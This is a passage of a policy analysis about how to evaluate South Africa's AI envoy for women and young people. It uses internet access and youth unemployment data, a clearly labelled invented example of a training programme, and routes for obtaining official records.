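- **A commitment.** A government or company promises something in writing, such as computing time for African researchers, after she has asked for it.

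For each result, there should be an earlier document showing her part in it. Confirmation from outside the women's department, such as from Ambassador Nkosi's mission, would make the claim much stronger. The first good opportunity to check is the next Dialogue, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue collected written suggestions for months beforehand, so if their successors do the same, the work should start early in 2027.

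### Inclusion and the people it is meant to reach

The women's department has already offered a useful way to break down its second aim. In September 2026 its deputy minister, Mmapaseka Steve Letsike, told a youth summit that digital inclusion now depends on "connection, capability and command". Connection is access to the internet, capability is what people can do with it, and command is the power to build technology, own it and help set its rules. SAnews' *Call for inclusive approach to AI revolution* (2026), which reported the speech, doesn't mention Jamme, although the speech covered her subject and she had held the post for two months.

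The *General Household Survey, 2025* from Stats SA, the national statistics agency, found that 85.6% of households had at least one member with some access to the internet, but most relied on mobile devices. Only 20.6% had a fixed connection at home, falling to 2.7% in rural areas. Income matters just as much. TIPS's *Access to broadband in South Africa* reports that fewer than 5% of the poorest 40% of households had home broadband in 2024, compared with about 60% of the richest tenth. A phone is enough for messages or a short lesson, but learning to program on one is difficult.

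These figures cover households, so they can hide differences within a home. If a father has a smartphone with data and his daughter doesn't, the household still counts as connected. The survey's internet tables aren't split by sex or disability either. It would be cheap and useful for the women's department to ask Stats SA for that breakdown before Jamme promotes any programme.

Capability is harder to measure, and employment is only a rough proxy for it. In the third quarter of 2026, the unemployment rate for people aged 15 to 34 was 47.3%, and 5.0 million were out of work, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). The rate fell by 0.1 percentage point from the previous quarter even though 5,000 fewer young people had jobs, because the number looking for work dropped faster.

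It therefore also helps to look at the share of young people who are not in employment, education or training. This was 45.6% in early 2026, and higher among young women, according to Stats SA's *South Africa’s Youth and the Labour Market in Q1 2026*. Among adults generally, unemployment was also higher for women, at 35.1% compared with 29.3% for men in an earlier quarter, according to Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate*.

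Generative AI could widen the gap between women and men. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, estimated that 4.7% of women's jobs worldwide were in the occupations most exposed to it, compared with 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries the figures were 9.6% and 3.5%. Much of the difference comes from clerical work, which employs many women. Exposure means AI could do a large part of a job's tasks, and the agency expected AI to change more jobs than it eliminated. The global averages can't be applied directly to South Africa, where many women work in private households, but they are a good reason to ask which women a training programme is for, because a bookkeeper whose work is changing needs a different course from a school-leaver who has never had a job.

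Command has the weakest baseline. SAnews' *AI must open doors for all women* (2026) reports that a keynote speaker at a government panel in August 2026 put women at 22% of AI professionals worldwide. That figure isn't specific to South Africa and would depend heavily on who counts as an AI professional. Stats SA's labour force survey records workers' sex and occupation, so the department could commission a national figure for technology jobs and use the same definition each year.

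The best argument for putting the envoy in the women's department is that these groups would have someone whose main task is to speak for them. Officials busy with data centres and regulators may well leave accessibility until the end. Letsike argued that accessibility should be part of a product's design from the start, and gave speech recognition and image description as examples of how AI can help persons with disabilities.

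The arrangement could separate work on inclusion from the drafting of the policy. Malatsi's officials are redrafting the policy, and Jamme has no known part in that work. If another department has its own AI envoy for women and young people, those officials could start to treat inclusion as that department's responsibility. Jamme might then give good speeches abroad without much change to the rules at home.

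On balance, the worry is stronger than the case against it, because nothing public shows the women's department and the communications department working together on AI since the appointment. The women's department can fairly reply that its whole mandate is to press other parts of government, and that Chikunga has a seat in the Cabinet, which must approve the redraft. But that pressure only helps if it changes the redraft.

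If the redraft is published, this will be fairly easy to check. The withdrawn version already had a lot of general language about inclusion, so more of it would prove nothing. A new and specific duty would be better evidence, such as testing public AI services with blind and deaf users before launch, or publishing training results by sex and disability. A dated submission from the women's department asking for that duty would link the duty to the department. If Jamme had worked on the submission, she could claim some of the credit.

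### Partnerships on whose terms

The argument for partnerships is that companies have money, courses and equipment that the women's department lacks, and Jamme knows many of the people who control those resources. No partnership she has arranged as envoy is public, so the baseline is zero. Projects that companies announced before July 2026 shouldn't count, including Microsoft's plan to spend R5.4 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in South Africa by the end of 2027.

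One serious objection is that training can't create enough jobs. The National Youth Development Agency responded to the unemployment figures in August 2026 by calling for investment and "deliberate employment creation", because it sees youth unemployment as a structural economic problem. A good course can help someone get a job, but if the number of vacancies stays the same, someone else doesn't get that job.

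That objection is mostly right, so a partnership should start with employers who expect to hire, which is much better than starting with a list of free courses. But training is still worthwhile, because some employers have vacancies they can't fill, and a woman who gains a technology job benefits even if the national rate doesn't move.

The other objection concerns bargaining. Adams (2026) argued in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* that the country was letting technology companies invest on their standard commercial terms. Adams, who founded a technology law consultancy, wanted minimum terms for foreign computing investments above R500 million. He thought the country could negotiate conditions such as control over South African data and the transfer of technology. An envoy eager to announce partnerships could make the problem worse by praising whatever a company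 offers.

Tough conditions might also drive some investors away, and Adams's opinion piece doesn't estimate how many. Jamme can't impose conditions, but she could refuse to promote a training deal unless the company agreed to publish how many people enrolled, finished and found work. Publishing those figures would cost the company little and make the deal far easier to judge.

### An invented example: 10,000 training places

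Suppose Jamme introduces a technology company to the women's department, and the company pledges to train 10,000 young South Africans in AI skills. The company, the pledge and the figures in the table are invented to show how to do the calculation, not to predict how a real programme would turn out.

| Stage | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Places pledged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who enrol | 6,000 | 9,000 |
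| People who finish | 2,400 | 6,300 |
| In work six months later | 960 | 3,780 |
| Would have been in work anyway | 720 | 2,520 |
| Extra people in work | 240 | 1,260 |
| Extra people in work because of the envoy | 60 | 1,260 |

In the weaker case, 60% of the places are filled, and 40% of those who enrol finish. Many learners might drop out because they run out of data or have to look after children. Of the 2,400 who finish, 40% have a job six months later. A press release could truthfully announce that 960 graduates were working.

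Some graduates would have found jobs without the course. To estimate how many, the organisers need a comparison group, ideally people who applied and narrowly missed a place. If there are more applicants than places, a lottery is the fairest way to choose, and it also makes the comparison reliable. Comparing graduates with all unemployed young people would overstate the course's effect, because those who finish are probably more determined than average.

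Here, 30% of the comparison group has found work, equal to 720 of the 2,400. The course has therefore put 240 extra people into jobs, and the headline figure of 10,000 is about 42 times that number. In the stronger case, more people enrol and finish, and 60% of them find work, compared with 40% of the comparison group. That means 1,260 extra people in work, which would be an excellent result, but the headline figure is still almost eight times as large.

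The envoy's share of the credit depends on what the company had planned before she got in touch. If it had already budgeted for 7,500 places and added 2,500 after meeting her, she could claim a quarter of the effect, or 60 people. If it had no plans for South Africa, the programme wouldn't exist without her introduction, but she would still share the credit with the company that paid for it and the teachers who taught it.

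Learners can benefit from a course without getting a new job. Some will go on to further study, earn more in their current job or use their new skills in a small business, and those who leave early may still have learned something. The organisers can measure these benefits too, if they decide how before the course begins. They should also count people rather than course enrolments.

The national unemployment rate can't be used to judge Jamme, because an effect as small as the one in this example wouldn't show up in it. An extra 240 people in work is roughly one for every 21,000 unemployed young people. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the number of young people without jobs fell by 23,000, almost a hundred times as many.

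### Getting the official records

Press statements will probably mention Jamme's successes and leave out the rest. Readers can check whether the appointment achieves its aims in better ways, none of which requires the department's cooperation.

| Route | Who can use it | Timing | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question in Parliament | A member of Parliament | Reply due within ten working days, with a possible extension | Dates, costs and names |
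| Annual performance plan | Anyone | Before MPs debate the department's budget, usually between March and May | Targets for the coming year |
| Annual report | Anyone | Within six months of the financial year's end on 31 March | Spending and results |
| Access to information request | Anyone | Decision within 30 days, extendable once by up to 30 more | Letters, contracts and other documents |

A parliamentary question is the quickest way to check once Parliament is sitting. Members of the public can't submit one, but they can ask an MP to do it, preferably one who sits on the committee that oversees the women's department. It would be better to ask for the date of each of Jamme's official engagements since 4 July 2026, the people she met, the cost to the department and any written agreement that followed than to ask what she has achieved, which invites praise. A minister can still give few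 details, but the answer goes on the public record and the MP can ask again.

The department's performance plan shows whether it takes the role seriously enough to set a target for it. The 2026/27 plan came before the appointment, so the 2027/28 plan is the first that could reasonably include her role. A numbered target would be much stronger evidence of commitment than a mention in the minister's foreword, because auditors examine how departments report against their targets.

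The annual report for 2026/27 should reach Parliament by the end of September 2027. If it is late, the Public Finance Management Act requires the minister to explain why in writing. The report will cover only about the first nine months of Jamme's appointment. Her costs may be too small to have their own line. If so, finding them would require another parliamentary question.

Under the Promotion of Access to Information Act, anyone can ask a public body for its records without giving a reason. The most useful records would be Jamme's letter of appointment and the department's 2025 agreement with iamtheCODE. The request goes to the department's information officer on a standard form. If someone sent it on 7 December 2026, the department would have to decide by 6 January 2027, or by 5 February with the full extension. It can take longer if the records contain a company's commercial information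 or someone's personal details, because the department has to notify that company or person first.

If the department doesn't reply in time, the law treats its silence as a refusal. The requester then has 60 days to lodge an internal appeal with the minister, so Chikunga or someone she has authorised would rule on a request about her own envoy. After that, the requester has 180 days to complain to the Information Regulator, an independent watchdog, or go to court. The law lets the department withhold some material, for example if releasing it would damage relations with another country. That exception could cover notes of a private meeting with a foreign minister, but it is hard to see how it would cover the length of Jamme's term.

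### Six, twelve and twenty-four months

On 4 January 2027, six months after the department's statement, it will be too early to judge results, so the test should be whether Jamme has started work and has what she needs to do it. The signs to look for are published terms of appointment, a declaration of her interests, and at least one official engagement with a date and a named counterpart. The department could produce all of these in a week. If they are missing in January, the next step is to file the information request and find an MP to ask a question when Parliament returns in February.

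By July 2027 there should be evidence of Jamme's influence. The action plan is due in February, the redrafted policy may have reached the Cabinet, and the New York Dialogue will be over. A good result would be one South African proposal with her documented involvement for the first aim, and one specific inclusion duty in the redraft for the second. For the third, one signed partnership with a start date, a budget and a promise to publish its results would be enough. A publicized meeting with a chief executive shouldn't count. Delays to the policy wouldn't be her fault, but she should still have results on the other two aims.

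The check in July 2028 should look at what happened to the learners. If a 12-week course began in September 2027, its learners would finish in December and the organisers could count how many were in work in June 2028. It would be too early to judge a year-long course that began at the same time by its learners' jobs, so the check would have to use completion instead. By then a reader could also consult the accounts for the year to May 2027, which Jamme's charity, iamtheCODE, must file in England by the end of March 2028. They may show whether companies that she dealt with as envoy had also become donors to the charity.

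One good result out of three by that date would justify an inexpensive honorary post. If there is still no documented engagement, partnership or contribution to a text, the department should let the appointment end or give the work to an official with the time and authority to do it.
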